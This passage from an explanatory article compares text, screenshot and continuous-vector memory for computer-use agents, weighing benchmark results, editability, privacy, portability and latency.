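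OSWorld results for individual programs fit the idea that words lose visual information. In the image editor GIMP, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 30.8% of the time without memory, 36.0% with ReasoningBank and 46.2% with continuous memory. In the code editor VS Code, where most of what matters is text, it succeeded 27.3% of the time with ReasoningBank and 18.2% with either continuous memory or no memory. But each program has only about 20 to 25 tasks, so continuous memory's lead in GIMP and ReasoningBank's lead in VS Code amount to two or three tasks each.

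The web results are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't show that images caused the improvement. For the web tasks, Wu and colleagues used about 1,400 runs to train the network that produces the vectors, while the textual methods received no training. Ferraz and colleagues found that training with retrieved runs can improve a model substantially, even when everything is plain text. The memories also differed in content, since continuous memory started from complete runs and both textual methods condensed them first.

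Wu and colleagues argue that a closer comparison isn't practical, because a textual method that could encode visual details would resemble their own. But they could have trained the same network on runs with the screenshots removed. If those vectors had worked equally well, the advantage would have come from the training or the compression, not the images.

Some of their findings suggest that the vectors work more like a rough outline of a run than a detailed picture. The largest gains were on tasks with reusable sequences of steps, such as searching for a course and filtering the results. The 32B model did best with four vectors per run, and performance eventually fell as the number increased. A handful of vectors can hardly store the exact position of every button on a dozen pages, but they might keep the few details that mattered.

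In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the agent written lessons from failed runs alongside the vectors. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate on Amazon tasks from 53.6% to 63.4%, but lowered it on recipe searches from 31.1% to 20.0%.

### What people can still read and change

The shop's manager can correct a text memory by replacing a word. A memory of screenshots is harder to search and edit, but people can still understand it, perhaps more easily than a long accessibility tree. Screenshots also record whatever else was on the screen, such as a customer's address. Choi and colleagues recommend filtering out sensitive content before storing anything. This might mean deleting a line of text, but with screenshots someone has to find and cover the address in every image that shows it.

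Nobody can read a vector this way. If the developer keeps the original runs, the manager can read those, but can't tell from the eight vectors made from a run which of its details survived. The vectors contain no words to correct, so the manager has to either delete the entire entry or edit the original run and encode it again. Even then, the manager can check the correction only by watching what the agent does.

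Researchers can still test whether an agent depends on its vectors by changing them, as others have done with text. Wu and colleagues replaced two of ten retrieved runs with less relevant ones and concluded that the agent still performed well. However, five of the six scores they give for the 7B model with intact memory match their main results for the 8B model, so it is hard to tell how much the replacement hurt performance. They also suggest that even unrelated runs contain useful patterns. It is equally possible that the agent makes little use of what distinguishes one run from another, and nobody could find out by reading the memory.

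Text is also easier to move between models than vectors are. A workflow written by a strong model can help a weaker one, and a developer who changes models can keep the same files. Vectors are made for a particular model, so a new model would probably need its own encoder and a new set of vectors, although Wu and colleagues trained their encoder in under 20 hours on one graphics processor. Their method also requires access to the model's input layer, which developers have with open-weight models but not normally with those they rent from OpenAI or Anthropic. The rented models do accept screenshots, so developers can store ordinary images as visual memory instead.

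Images take longer to process than text, though the difference varies. In Roh and colleagues' tests, a step on AITW took 1.15 seconds with text memory and 1.28 seconds with image memory. On MobileMiniWoB++, the times were 0.89 and 1.56 seconds.

*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 297 designs for multimodal memory, describes a trade-off between text and images. Text is compact and easy to edit, but whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter later. Original images keep details that nobody thought to describe, but they take more resources to store and retrieve. For the shop's old order page, a text record would probably have been enough, because the link was labelled "Return item". After the redesign, the note "click the return button" is much less useful than one that describes a curved arrow to the right of the product. Better instructions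 for writing the notes could solve that problem without storing images.

A memory can also use images to find past experience and words to present it. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SE-GA*, score each stored run by how well it matches both the new instruction and the current screenshot:

$$S = \lambda \, \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{text}} + (1-\lambda) \, \mathrm{Sim}_{\text{image}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Only the written summaries of the best matches enter the prompt, so an agent on the redesigned page could retrieve a run from a similar-looking page and still receive advice that people can read and correct. But retrieving the right run won't help if its summary doesn't mention the arrow.

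Guo and colleagues found that many systems combine several forms of memory, often by linking a short description to the original evidence. In the shop's case, the entry might read "To return an item, click the curved arrow beside it" and link to a small picture of the arrow. The manager could correct the sentence, and the agent could check the picture. Showing both forms at every step hurt the agent's performance on LearnGUI, so it may be better to let the agent open the picture only when the words aren't enough.
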